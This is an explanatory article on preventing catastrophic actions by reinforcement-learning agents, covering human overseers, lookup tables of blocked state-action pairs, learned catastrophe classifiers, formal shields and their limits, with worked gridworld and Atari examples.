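# Preventing Catastrophic Actions in Reinforcement Learning: From Lookup Tables to Learned Classifiers

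## Catastrophic actions and why trial and error cannot avoid them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward (positive or negative), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go and that learn Atari video games from the screen image alone. An agent that learns from its errors has to make some. An error in a game loses points, but a single error on a road or a factory floor can injure somebody or destroy something for good.

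The usual remedy is to have an overseer, either a person or a program standing in for one, who sees each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it. The strength of the safety guarantee depends largely on whether anyone can specify the dangerous actions in advance.

### A robot near a ledge

For example, a delivery robot might work on a loading platform laid out as a grid, five squares wide and four deep. The southern side is a ledge with a two-metre drop, and the other sides are walled except for a doorway at the western end of the row beside the ledge. The robot can move one square north, south, east or west. A run ends when the robot leaves by the doorway, which earns a reward of 10, or goes over the ledge, which earns −100. Every other move earns 0.

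The robot's state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square it occupies. Its actions are the four moves. With 20 squares and four moves, there are 80 state-action pairs, and five of them end in a fall: moving south from each of the five squares beside the ledge. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that, for each state, either picks an action or gives each action a probability.

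The platform is a Markov decision process. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) defines such a process by five components: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, the reward for each such transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The robot's square meets that condition if the robot comes to a complete stop after every move. If the robot could still be rolling, the state would also have to include its speed.

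The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts now. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the return as the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would select it, and then follows $\pi$.

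Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the policy takes the shortest route to the doorway, and the robot stands beside the ledge in the third square from the door. It leaves on its third move, so $V$ is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. $Q$ for moving west is also 8.1. A step north or east delays the exit by two moves, so $Q$ for either is about 6.6. $Q$ for a step south is −100. An agent that knew these four values would never step south, but an agent learning by trial and error has to step south to learn the last one.

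### Poor actions and catastrophic ones

Stepping east is a poor action because it wastes time. Stepping south is a different kind of action, but the arithmetic so far does not show this because it scores both on one scale. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. On this view, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may never hit a pedestrian. The paper deliberately gives no formula and leaves the overseer to decide which actions are catastrophic. An earlier paper from an overlapping group, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), describes a catastrophic action as orders of magnitude worse than an ordinary mistake.

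The two definitions can conflict. An agent that maximises expected return will risk any finite penalty, however large, for a higher reward if the penalty is unlikely enough. Suppose the next square west along the ledge is wet, and a robot that crosses it slides over the edge with probability $p$. The direct route is worth 8.1 if the robot doesn't slip, while a detour through the second row avoids the wet square and is worth about 6.6. With a penalty of 100 for falling, the direct route has an expected return of $8.1(1-p) - 100p$, which beats the detour whenever $p$ is below about 1.4 percent. With a penalty of 10,000, the robot still crosses the wet square if the risk is under one in 6,500. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what is below the ledge. If a person is there, an overseer may want to rule out the move altogether, which a penalty alone cannot do.

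### Why the first fall has to happen

Q-learning, one of the field's early breakthroughs, shows the difficulty most plainly. It keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state-action pair, and after each move revises the one entry for the pair it has just tried:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the state the agent reaches, and $\alpha$ is a step size that controls how far the estimate moves.

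Suppose all 80 entries start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In a square beside the ledge, the entry for "south" then has the same value as the entry for "north". It stays at zero until the robot goes over the ledge, because the robot's other moves revise other entries. The fall lowers it to −50, which gives the robot its first reason to avoid the move. The next square along has its own entry for "south", which this fall doesn't change. The robot therefore has to fall from each of the five squares beside the ledge to learn to avoid the move in all of them.

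The agent could avoid stepping south by luck, but it has to explore, because an untried action may be better than the familiar one. In a common scheme, the agent chooses its move at random one time in ten. With four moves available, it has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping south on each visit to a ledge square, even if its current estimates always favour some other move. Over a hundred visits, the chance of at least one fall is 92 percent.

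The proof that Q-learning converges on the correct values requires the agent to keep updating every state-action pair. Sutton and Barto explain that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case has the same requirement. For a robot that learns only by acting, updating the pair "ledge, south" means falling off. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and receives a reward of −100 for going over. With Q-learning, it finds the shortest path, along the edge, but still falls occasionally because some of its moves are random. With a related method called Sarsa, whose estimates take the random moves into account, it settles on a longer path further from the edge, but it also learns to do this by falling. The falls do no lasting harm in the exercise because the agent goes straight back to the start.

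Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly from experience, without building a model of how the environment works. Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applies this to a self-driving car that receives a penalty for running people over. The car learns to avoid this only after doing it many times, and may later forget because a long stretch of safe driving provides no further examples of the penalty.

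The qualifications leave several ways out, and Saunders and colleagues discuss three of them:

- An agent can fall off simulated ledges and carry the lesson to real ones. That works only as far as the simulation is accurate, and for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately. Tasks that involve people are also the ones where safety matters most.
- An agent can begin by imitating a careful human. Any gap between the human's behaviour and the copy can still produce an unsafe action, and later trial-and-error training can bring in new ones.
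- An agent can learn a world model, that is, a model that predicts what follows from an action, and work out from safe experience that a fall would be bad. Chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever touched. Saunders and colleagues list this only as a promising technique for later work. The obvious catch is that the model has to be right about places the agent has never been.

An overseer supplies the knowledge the robot lacks. When the robot proposes a step south, the overseer blocks it and the robot receives the penalty without falling. This works only if the overseer acts in time. The ledge is what Saunders and colleagues call a locally avoidable catastrophe, one that the overseer can still avert at the last step. If the robot were heavy and rolling fast toward the edge, the overseer would have to stop it several squares earlier.

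### Storing each danger, or learning to recognise it

No person can watch an agent forever, so the overseer's judgements must be put in a form that a program can apply. The simplest is a lookup table, here a list of the catastrophic state-action pairs. Five of the platform's 80 pairs are on the list. A person who judges one pair per second can judge all 80 in under a minute and a half, and no entry affects any other.

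A neural network instead computes its output from the input using adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and it uses the same weights for every state. There are normally far fewer weights than states, so training on one state changes the output for many others. Training on one example of a ledge can improve the network's output for ledges it was not trained on, provided their inputs are similar. It can also make the output worse for other states. Sutton and Barto note that when there are more states than weights, improving the estimate for one state always worsens it for others. They call generalisation, which means applying experience from a limited set of states to a much larger one, the key issue in problems of this size.

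A classifier is a trained model that sorts its inputs into categories. A catastrophe classifier takes a state and a proposed action and labels the pair catastrophic or safe. Usually it produces a score between 0 and 1, and the designer picks a threshold above which the program blocks the action. Give the robot a camera in place of its grid reference, and imagine these scores for four proposed moves:

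| Proposed move | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Over the ledge, in daylight | catastrophic | 0.97 |
| Over the ledge, in shadow | catastrophic | 0.35 |
| Across a dark painted stripe | safe | 0.40 |
| Across open floor | safe | 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the robot goes over the ledge in shadow. This is a miss, a catastrophic action that the classifier allows. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 prevents the miss but causes a false alarm, because the program now blocks the robot at the painted stripe. No threshold gets all four cases right, since the stripe scores higher than the shadowed ledge. A miss destroys the robot, while a false alarm only forces it to take a detour, so a designer will lean toward a low threshold. But a threshold low enough to block every action would keep the robot perfectly safe and prevent it from learning anything.

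Developers estimate a classifier's error rate by testing it on examples held out of training. The estimate holds only if the cases the classifier meets in use resemble those examples. A change in the kinds of states and actions it meets is called a distribution shift, and a learning agent will almost certainly cause one as its behaviour improves. The robot at first wanders all over the platform, but once it has learned the short route, it spends most of its time beside the ledge, at angles and speeds that were rare in the training data. Abel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own proposal, because preventing every catastrophe requires a strong guarantee about generalisation, and the usual theory of generalisation assumes a fixed distribution.

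### Finite does not mean listable

Abel and colleagues use a table for finite environments and a classifier for what they call the infinite case, where there are infinitely many catastrophic actions. This is the wrong criterion for choosing between the two methods, though the distinction is natural in mathematics.

The Atari 2600, a 1977 home games console that became a standard testing ground for reinforcement learning, is a finite machine. It has 128 bytes of working memory, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the paper that introduced the software most researchers use to run its games. That is 1,024 bits, each either 0 or 1, so the memory can be in $2^{1024}$ states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. At the software's top speed of 6,000 frames a second, with one state per frame, going through them all would take about $10^{297}$ years.

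*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) also shows that memory is the right thing to count, because the 128 bytes determine everything that can happen next in the 98 supported games that use a joystick. Six other games use a paddle, a rotating dial whose position is also part of the state.

Most of those memory patterns never occur in any game, so the number of reachable states must be far smaller than $10^{308}$, but it is still too large to list. Nelson enumerated the states reachable from the start of 103 games, stopping each count at the first frame where it passed a million, which took 86.5 hours of processor time. In the median game, each state led to an average of 1.19 new ones per frame. At 60 frames a second, that multiplies the number of new states by about 34,000 every second. If the rate held for five seconds, there would be more than $10^{22}$ of them.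 Growth would probably slow as different lines of play reached the same states, but not by enough to make it feasible to list the states of a whole game.

An infinite environment, on the other hand, can be easy. If the robot can stand anywhere on the platform instead of on 20 squares, it has infinitely many possible positions, but one line of code can still cover them all by blocking any move that would carry the robot past the southern edge. Abel and colleagues used a similar rule in Catcher, a simplified relative of the video game Pong, where they made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. Their program checked each proposed action against the limit and needed no list of states. Saunders and colleagues observe that such rules are inadequate when accidents are varied, because nobody can write a rule for every way that something might go wrong.

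It therefore matters whether somebody can list the dangers, or capture them in a rule, before the agent meets them. If so, the overseer's knowledge can be complete. The platform's five-line list guarantees that the robot never steps over the ledge, provided the list is complete and the sensors report the right square. The list takes a person a minute or two to write, and the blocked moves may also affect the robot's learning. A classifier working from camera images has to be right about ledges that nobody showed it, and may need thousands of labelled examples to get there. Having people watch an Atari agent frame by frame involves different trade-offs, as does having an agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. These methods should be compared by what each guarantees, what it assumes, how much human labour it needs, and how much it interferes with the agent's own learning or work.

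## A gridworld where every catastrophic action fits in a table

On a small grid, an overseer can guarantee that no catastrophic action takes effect. Abel and colleagues show how in a gridworld with lava pits. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal square, −200 for entering lava and 0 for any other move. A short program passes the agent's actions to the grid and returns states and rewards to the agent. It doesn't need access to the agent's code, so it works with any learning algorithm.

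### From proposed action to stored pair

Suppose the agent is in column 3, row 4, and proposes to move down. There is no lava below, so the move goes ahead and the agent arrives in row 3. It then proposes to move right, where there is a pit.

1. The program looks for the pair "this square, right" in its table. On the first attempt the pair is missing, so the human decides.
2. The human blocks the move, and nothing reaches the grid.
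3. The program returns the same square to the agent as its next state, with a reward of −200 or lower.
4. The program stores the pair, and from then on blocks it without the human.
5. The agent proposes another action from the same square.

The agent gets no sign that anyone intervened. When it tries to move right from that square, it stays where it was and loses 200 points, so it becomes less likely to try the move again.

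Abel and colleagues state in a formal remark that, for any set of state-action pairs, the protocol ensures that the agent never carries out any of them. This follows trivially because the program doesn't pass those actions on. The hard part is getting the right set. The protocol also assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent chooses another action. This is true of a gridworld but not of a fast-moving car, where the overseer would have to substitute a safe action such as braking.

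### Knowing when the table is complete

Abel and colleagues suggest that the human can "retire" once the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once. But the human sees only past attempts, so to know that none remain, they must know how many catastrophic state-action pairs exist. Someone who knows which pairs those are could have filled in the table before training.

Even if the agent goes a long time without proposing a new catastrophic action, the table may still be incomplete. The randomly exploring agent on the loading platform had an 8 percent chance of making 100 visits without proposing to step off the ledge. If ten squares border lava and the agent visits each 100 times, then at the same odds per square there is a 56 percent chance that the table lacks at least one catastrophic pair.

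In practice the visits will be uneven, which makes the problem worse. Once the agent has learned a good route, it rarely goes anywhere else, so it rarely proposes new catastrophic actions even if the table is incomplete. If the human stops supervising at that point, a random detour can still take the agent into lava.

On a small grid, the human can judge every state-action pair in advance. Alternatively, the table could store safe verdicts as well as catastrophic ones, and the program could stop and call the human whenever the agent proposes a pair with no verdict. The table would not need to be complete, because the program would never let through an action the human hadn't judged. The human would judge only the pairs the agent proposes, each once, but would have to stay on call. On the loading platform there would be at most 80 calls, but in an Atari game they would continue for as long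 as the agent kept reaching new states.

Either way, the verdicts have to be right, because the table will repeat a wrong verdict every time its pair comes up. A person who misjudges one pair in a thousand has about an 8 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 80 pairs.

### How large the penalty must be

The table keeps the agent out of the lava whatever the penalty. The penalty is meant to teach the agent to do something useful instead of proposing blocked moves.

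Let $V(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ using permitted actions only. An agent that proposes a blocked action once, and behaves optimally from then on, receives the penalty $r_{\text{bad}}$ and is back in $s$ one step later. That is worth

$$r_{\text{bad}} + \gamma V(s).$$

The best permitted action is worth $V(s)$. The agent therefore never prefers the blocked action if $r_{\text{bad}} + \gamma V(s) < V(s)$, which rearranges to

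$$r_{\text{bad}} < (1-\gamma)\,V(s).$$

If this condition holds in every state that has a blocked action, the optimal policy with the blocks in place is the same as the optimal policy among permitted actions. In other words, collecting the penalty forever, which is worth $r_{\text{bad}}/(1-\gamma)$, must be worse than doing the task.

In the lava gridworld, permitted moves earn either 0 or +1, so $V(s)$ is never negative. Any penalty below zero is therefore enough, and the −200 is far larger than necessary. A small penalty can fail when ordinary moves have negative rewards. Suppose each move earns −1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent stands beside the lava, 12 moves from the exit. Walking to the exit has a return of about −7.2, so the penalty must be below −0.72. With a penalty of −0.01, the value Abel and colleagues use in a taxi-driving task, trying to enter the lava forever and being blocked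 each time has a return of −0.1. That is then the best policy, so the agent stays out of the lava but never reaches the exit.

The usual convergence proofs also still hold with blocking, as long as the overseer's corrections stay fixed over time, a condition given in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). The agent is then learning in an ordinary Markov decision process with slightly different rules. The lava protocol meets this condition even while the table is filling up, because a catastrophic move has the same result whether the human or the table blocks it. The protocol would no longer meet it if the human blocked a move and later allowed it.

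### Pruning with an approximate Q function

An overseer may have no list of catastrophes but still have a rough idea of how good each action is. Abel and colleagues prove a result for this case. Write $Q^*$ for the action-value function of the best possible policy and $Q_H$ for the human's estimate of it. The premise is that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\beta$:

$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q_H(s,a)| \le \beta \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

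In each state, the program blocks every action whose estimate falls more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate. This rule never blocks an optimal action, and it blocks every action more than $4\beta$ worse than optimal.

For the first half, let $a^*$ be an optimal action in state $s$ and let $b$ be the action with the highest estimate. Then

$$Q_H(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - \beta \ge Q^*(s,b) - \beta \ge Q_H(s,b) - 2\beta.$$

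The first and last steps follow from the premise, and the middle one holds because no action is better than $a^*$. So the estimate for $a^*$ is within $2\beta$ of the top estimate, and $a^*$ survives.

For the second half, let $a$ be any action that survives. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_H(s,a) - \beta \ge Q_H(s,b) - 3\beta \ge Q_H(s,a^*) - 3\beta \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 4\beta.$$

The loading platform shows the rule at work. With $\beta = 5$, the estimates for the third square from the door might look like this:

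| Move | True value | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 8.1 | 4 | allowed |
| North | 6.6 | 11 | allowed |
| East | 6.6 | 5 | allowed |
| South, over the ledge | −100 | −96 | blocked |

The highest estimate is 11, so the cut-off is 1. The human wrongly ranks north above west, but the rule does not block west, so the agent can still discover that west is better. The step south is about 108 worse than the best move, so the rule is certain to block it as long as $\beta$ is below 27.

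Because the rule relies on expected return, it can allow actions that carry a small risk of disaster. On the loading platform, crossing the wet square was optimal whenever a slip was unlikely enough. The rule never blocks an optimal action, so in those cases it always lets the robot cross, even if the overseer finds the risk unacceptable.

### Why small losses add up

Abel and colleagues also state the result in a stronger form, about the agent's whole policy. If $L_t$ is the agent's policy after $t$ steps, they write that

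$$V^{L_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - 4\beta$$

at all times. The proof doesn't establish this, and it is false. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and behaving optimally ever after, whereas an agent that is still learning can make the same mistake at every step.

One state is enough for a counterexample. Suppose there are two actions, both of which lead straight back to the same state. The good one pays 1 and the bad one pays $1 - 4\beta$. Taking the bad action once costs exactly $4\beta$. Now let the human's estimate be $\beta$ too low for the good action and $\beta$ too high for the bad one, as the premise allows. The estimates then differ by only $2\beta$, so the bad action survives. An agent that always takes it loses $4\beta$ now, $4\beta\gamma$ on the next step, and so on, for a total of

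$$4\beta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{4\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is $40\beta$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $400\beta$.

The loss in any state is at most $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$. Let $D$ be the largest loss in any state. In the worst state, the agent loses at most $4\beta$ through its choice of action and at most $\gamma D$, after discounting, from then on. So $D \le 4\beta + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound. The corrected remark should use this bound instead of $4\beta$.

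Singh and Yee (1994) had already given a bound of the same form in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in its estimates. The bound for pruning is twice as large because the agent may take any surviving action, including the worst. Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail completely while losing little discounted reward. In the lava gridworld with $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal 30 moves away is worth only about 0.05, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

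The statement about single actions is correct, and it is the more useful one for preventing catastrophes. The rule catches any single step that causes the whole loss, as at the ledge. The correction matters when harm builds up through many small steps, each of which the rule allows.

### Worst-case error and average error

All of this depends on $\beta$ being the largest error over every state and action, which can be checked for a small table with a known model. Singh and Yee give a method, dating back to 1971, that recalculates the value of every state once from the values of the states that follow it and records the largest change, $\delta$. The largest remaining error is then at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Because this check must visit every state, it works only for problems small enough to use a table.

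Training on samples ordinarily controls the average error, which can be far smaller than the largest error. Suppose a learned estimate is exactly right for 79 of the platform's 80 pairs but gives one step over the ledge a value of 8 instead of −100. The average error is 108/80, or 1.35. A designer who set $\beta$ to that average would block any action whose estimate is more than 2.7 below the top one. The step over the ledge has an estimate of 8 and the best move has 8.1, so the step would be allowed.

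This is common in trained neural networks. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network to reproduce a wavy curve from 1,000 evenly distributed samples. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big.

They also proved that more data is not a practical remedy in general. Their theorem is about reconstructing an unknown function from its values at chosen points, knowing only that some ReLU network (a standard type of neural network) of a given size computes it. To get a small error at every input, any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, however it chooses the sample points. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of at most 1/1,024, their formula gives roughly $10^{160}$ samples, far more than there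 are atoms in the universe. For a small average error, the number of samples need only grow polynomially.

The theorem is about the hardest functions in a very broad class. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer samples may be enough if the designer knows more about the function, for example that a simple polynomial approximates it. Real danger zones may well have simple shapes, but the designer would have to know this beforehand, and a low average error on test data doesn't show that they do.

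### Computing the table from a model

A program can produce the complete list without anyone watching the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer supplies a formal statement of what must never happen and a finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. Before training starts, the program uses these to compute a "shield", which specifies the actions to block in each state.

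The calculation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with the set of unsafe states, then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until no more states can be added. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead into the set. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows only linearly with the size of the model.

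Working backwards in this way also covers catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a car heading for a cliff. If a human stored only the final move over the edge, the table would be accurate but useless, because by then it would be too late to avoid the fall.

Their worked example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The program worked out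 both limits itself and computed the shield in under a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield keeps the agent from breaking the safety rule in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, no later behaviour could remove the risk of breaking the rule once the agent has taken that action.

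A shield takes little human labour once the model exists, but the model itself may be incomplete. If it wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter that state. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without some model there is no way to know which actions are allowed.

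The model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, which often makes it far smaller than the environment. In one of their experiments, a simulated car drives around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, but the shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. In another, an agent plays the Atari submarine game Seaquest from the screen image, while a shield reads the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers from the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out, but doesn't protect it from enemy submarines because they are not in the shield's model.

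*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that automatically generates the model of a gridworld with lava and stores a risk for every state-action pair before training. The risk is the probability of ending up in lava if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. The designer picks a threshold, and the shield blocks every action whose risk is above it. In the test grid, slippery tiles give the agent a 10 percent chance of sliding north or south. With thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the agents rarely fell into the lava and learned early to reach the goal. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

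With a threshold above zero, risk can accumulate as the $4\beta$ losses do. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of states in which a risky action has a 10 percent chance of disaster and a safe action has none. A shield that limits the risk to 10 percent over four steps allows the risky action at the start, because the agent could take only safe actions afterward. It allows the risky action again at the next step for the same reason. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 34 percent chance of disaster. An overseer who wants the limit to apply to the whole run must track the risks already taken, which makes the shield harder to compute and more restrictive.

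### The cost of a finer grid

Most physical quantities are continuous, so a shield or a table needs somebody to cut them into cells first. With 100 values for each of $n$ quantities, there are $100^n$ cells:

| System | Quantities | Cells | Time at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: height and speed | 2 | $10^4$ | 10 microseconds |
| Robot on a floor: position and heading | 3 | $10^6$ | 1 millisecond |
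| Drone: position and velocity in three dimensions | 6 | $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes |
| Arm with seven joints: angles and speeds | 14 | $10^{28}$ | 300 billion years |

Even with only one action to judge in each cell, a person who judged one cell per second would need about three hours for the ball, 12 days for the floor robot and 32,000 years for the drone.

A hundred values may also be too few. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, computed a shield for a player who must keep a ball bouncing. They divided the ball's speed into 1,300 steps and its height into 550, with separate cells for a ball in the air and a stopped ball, for a total of 1,430,000 cells. The calculation took 218 seconds. With coarser grids, the shield blocked more actions, or the calculation found no safe action anywhere. A cell counts as safe only if every point in it is safe, so a large cell that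 crosses the boundary between safe and unsafe states is marked unsafe even if most of it is safe.

Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so Brorholt and colleagues merged them and compressed the shield to 2,972 regions. This saved storage, but the program still had to compute all the cells first. They saved much more when they described the ball by its mechanical energy instead of its height. The shield then needed only 1,300 cells and took five seconds to compute. Choosing that variable took some knowledge of physics, and nobody has a comparable trick for every system.

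The guarantee also became weaker. A cell contains infinitely many points, so the program simulates a few from each cell and assumes that the rest behave similarly. Because of that assumption, the shield no longer comes with a proof, though the statistical evidence for the ball's shield is good. When Brorholt and colleagues tested it, an agent trained under it had no failures in 10,000 runs, which puts the chance of failure below about 0.05 percent with 99 percent confidence.

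Reported limits on the number of states vary widely. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), traditional methods often fail beyond 10,000 states. That paper covers the harder case in which the agent sees only part of the state, and its method divides the environment into loosely connected regions and computes a smaller shield for each. Pranger and Könighofer say their own software is limited to small state spaces because it lists every state individually.

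Other recent work relaxes the need for a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles unknown transition probabilities by learning a model from sampled transitions and computing a shield from it, but it assumes a simulator is available to collect the samples. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also works from data, but its guarantees hold only for a finite set of actions and for states that are either discrete or continuous with few dimensions. Learning the model saves the designer some work but does not reduce the number of cells.

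### Looking ahead in the Atari emulator

An Atari game has too many states to list, but its emulator is a perfect model that a program can consult at any moment. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses the emulator to check only the states just ahead of the agent. Before each action, the shield runs the game forward in the emulator for a fixed number of steps, $H$, and rules out any action that has no safe continuation of that length. The agent then takes whichever remaining action it ranks highest. If no action is safe, it takes the action it would have taken without the shield.

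They wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games, from not losing a life to not overheating a gun. They then tested unshielded agents trained with five leading algorithms of the time. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for all the agents. In the shooting game Assault, for example, firing too often overheats the gun and costs a life. An agent can always avoid this by not firing on the last frame before the gun would overheat, but none reliably did.

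With $H = 5$, the shield completely fixed problems of this kind in both agents tested, without further training, but it made no difference to many other problems. For the agent trained with DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run both with and without the shield.

The reason is that looking further ahead takes far more computation. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, so there are up to $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. The shield rarely has to try them all, because it starts with the agent's preferred actions and tries others only when those lead to a catastrophe. But in Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, and even 100 steps would mean up to $10^{125}$ sequences. A shield that checks only five steps ahead can steer the agent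 into a position where disaster is certain on the sixth, so it gives much less protection than the water tank's shield, which covers all future time.

The method also depends on trying a move in the emulator and then undoing it. Tasks outside games rarely come with such an exact simulator. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned world model, so it offers bounds on the probability of predicting a violation correctly, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues could check each sequence exactly.

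## Replacing the table with a classifier, and how reliable it must be

When there are too many states to list, Abel and colleagues keep the blocking and the penalty from the lava gridworld but replace the table with a classifier. An appendix to their paper outlines the procedure:

1. A human watches the agent and blocks each catastrophic action it proposes.
2. A program stores every state-action pair the agent visits, with the label "catastrophic" if the human blocked it and "safe" if not.
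3. Once there are enough labelled pairs, the human trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest.
4. If the classifier passes, it replaces the human. Otherwise the human goes on watching and labelling until a classifier does pass.

Their Catcher experiment used a hand-written speed check to block actions, so it did not test these steps. Saunders and colleagues later tried them with a human watching an agent play Atari games.

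The human may have to watch for a very long time. Abel and colleagues suggest enlarging the dataset by adding noise to real states while keeping their labels, or by sampling extra states from an accurate generative model. Both methods are weakest for dangerous states, where they matter most. Near a ledge, moving the robot a few centimetres can turn a safe step into a fatal one, so the old label may be wrong. A generative model has the least data about rare and dangerous states.

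Their main claim is that if the classifier can learn the class of catastrophic actions, the procedure prevents all catastrophes and has minimal side effects on the agent's learning. If "learn" means making no mistake on any pair the agent will ever propose, the classifier is as good as a complete table, and the claim follows almost by definition, at least for dangers that the overseer can still avert at the last step. The claim is false if "learn" has its usual statistical meaning.

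### What "learnable" guarantees

The usual definition of learnability goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A class of rules is learnable if, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, a learner with enough examples can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a rule that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases from that distribution.

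This bounds the average error, which can be tiny even for a useless classifier. If one proposed action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a classifier that never blocks anything is wrong only 0.01 percent of the time.

The fixed distribution is a problem even when the classifier is good. Suppose the robot on the loading platform can stand anywhere and moves half a metre at a time, so that a step south is catastrophic within 50 cm of the edge. The classifier has to learn this cut-off from 1,000 examples scattered over four metres. The nearest example on each side will typically be about 4 mm from the true cut-off, so a classifier that puts its cut-off between them will misclassify roughly 0.2 percent of positions at most. If it chooses 49.8 cm, and the shortest route runs as close to the ledge as the classifier allows, the robot will learn to step south from 49.9 cm and fall.

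A more careful learner would block every step it can't show to be safe, by putting the cut-off at the nearest safe example. It would never let an unsafe step through, but it would raise false alarms in a strip a few millimetres wide. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) describes a general version of this aim, in which the learner must make almost no false negatives while keeping false positives as low as possible. Both kinds of error are still measured over a fixed distribution.

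Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed a stricter standard, which *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) summarises. The learner must never be wrong, but it may answer "I don't know" on rare occasions. One way to meet the standard is to keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and answer only when they all agree. If the true rule is among the candidates, every answer is right, whatever distribution the question came from. According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), any learner that answers where this one abstains risks being wrong.

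A catastrophe classifier of this kind could block the action or call the human whenever it couldn't determine whether an action was catastrophic. Distribution shift would then cause more interruptions but no missed catastrophes. However, the interruptions may never become rare. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that, for some classes of rules, no such learner can guarantee rare interruptions on every distribution.

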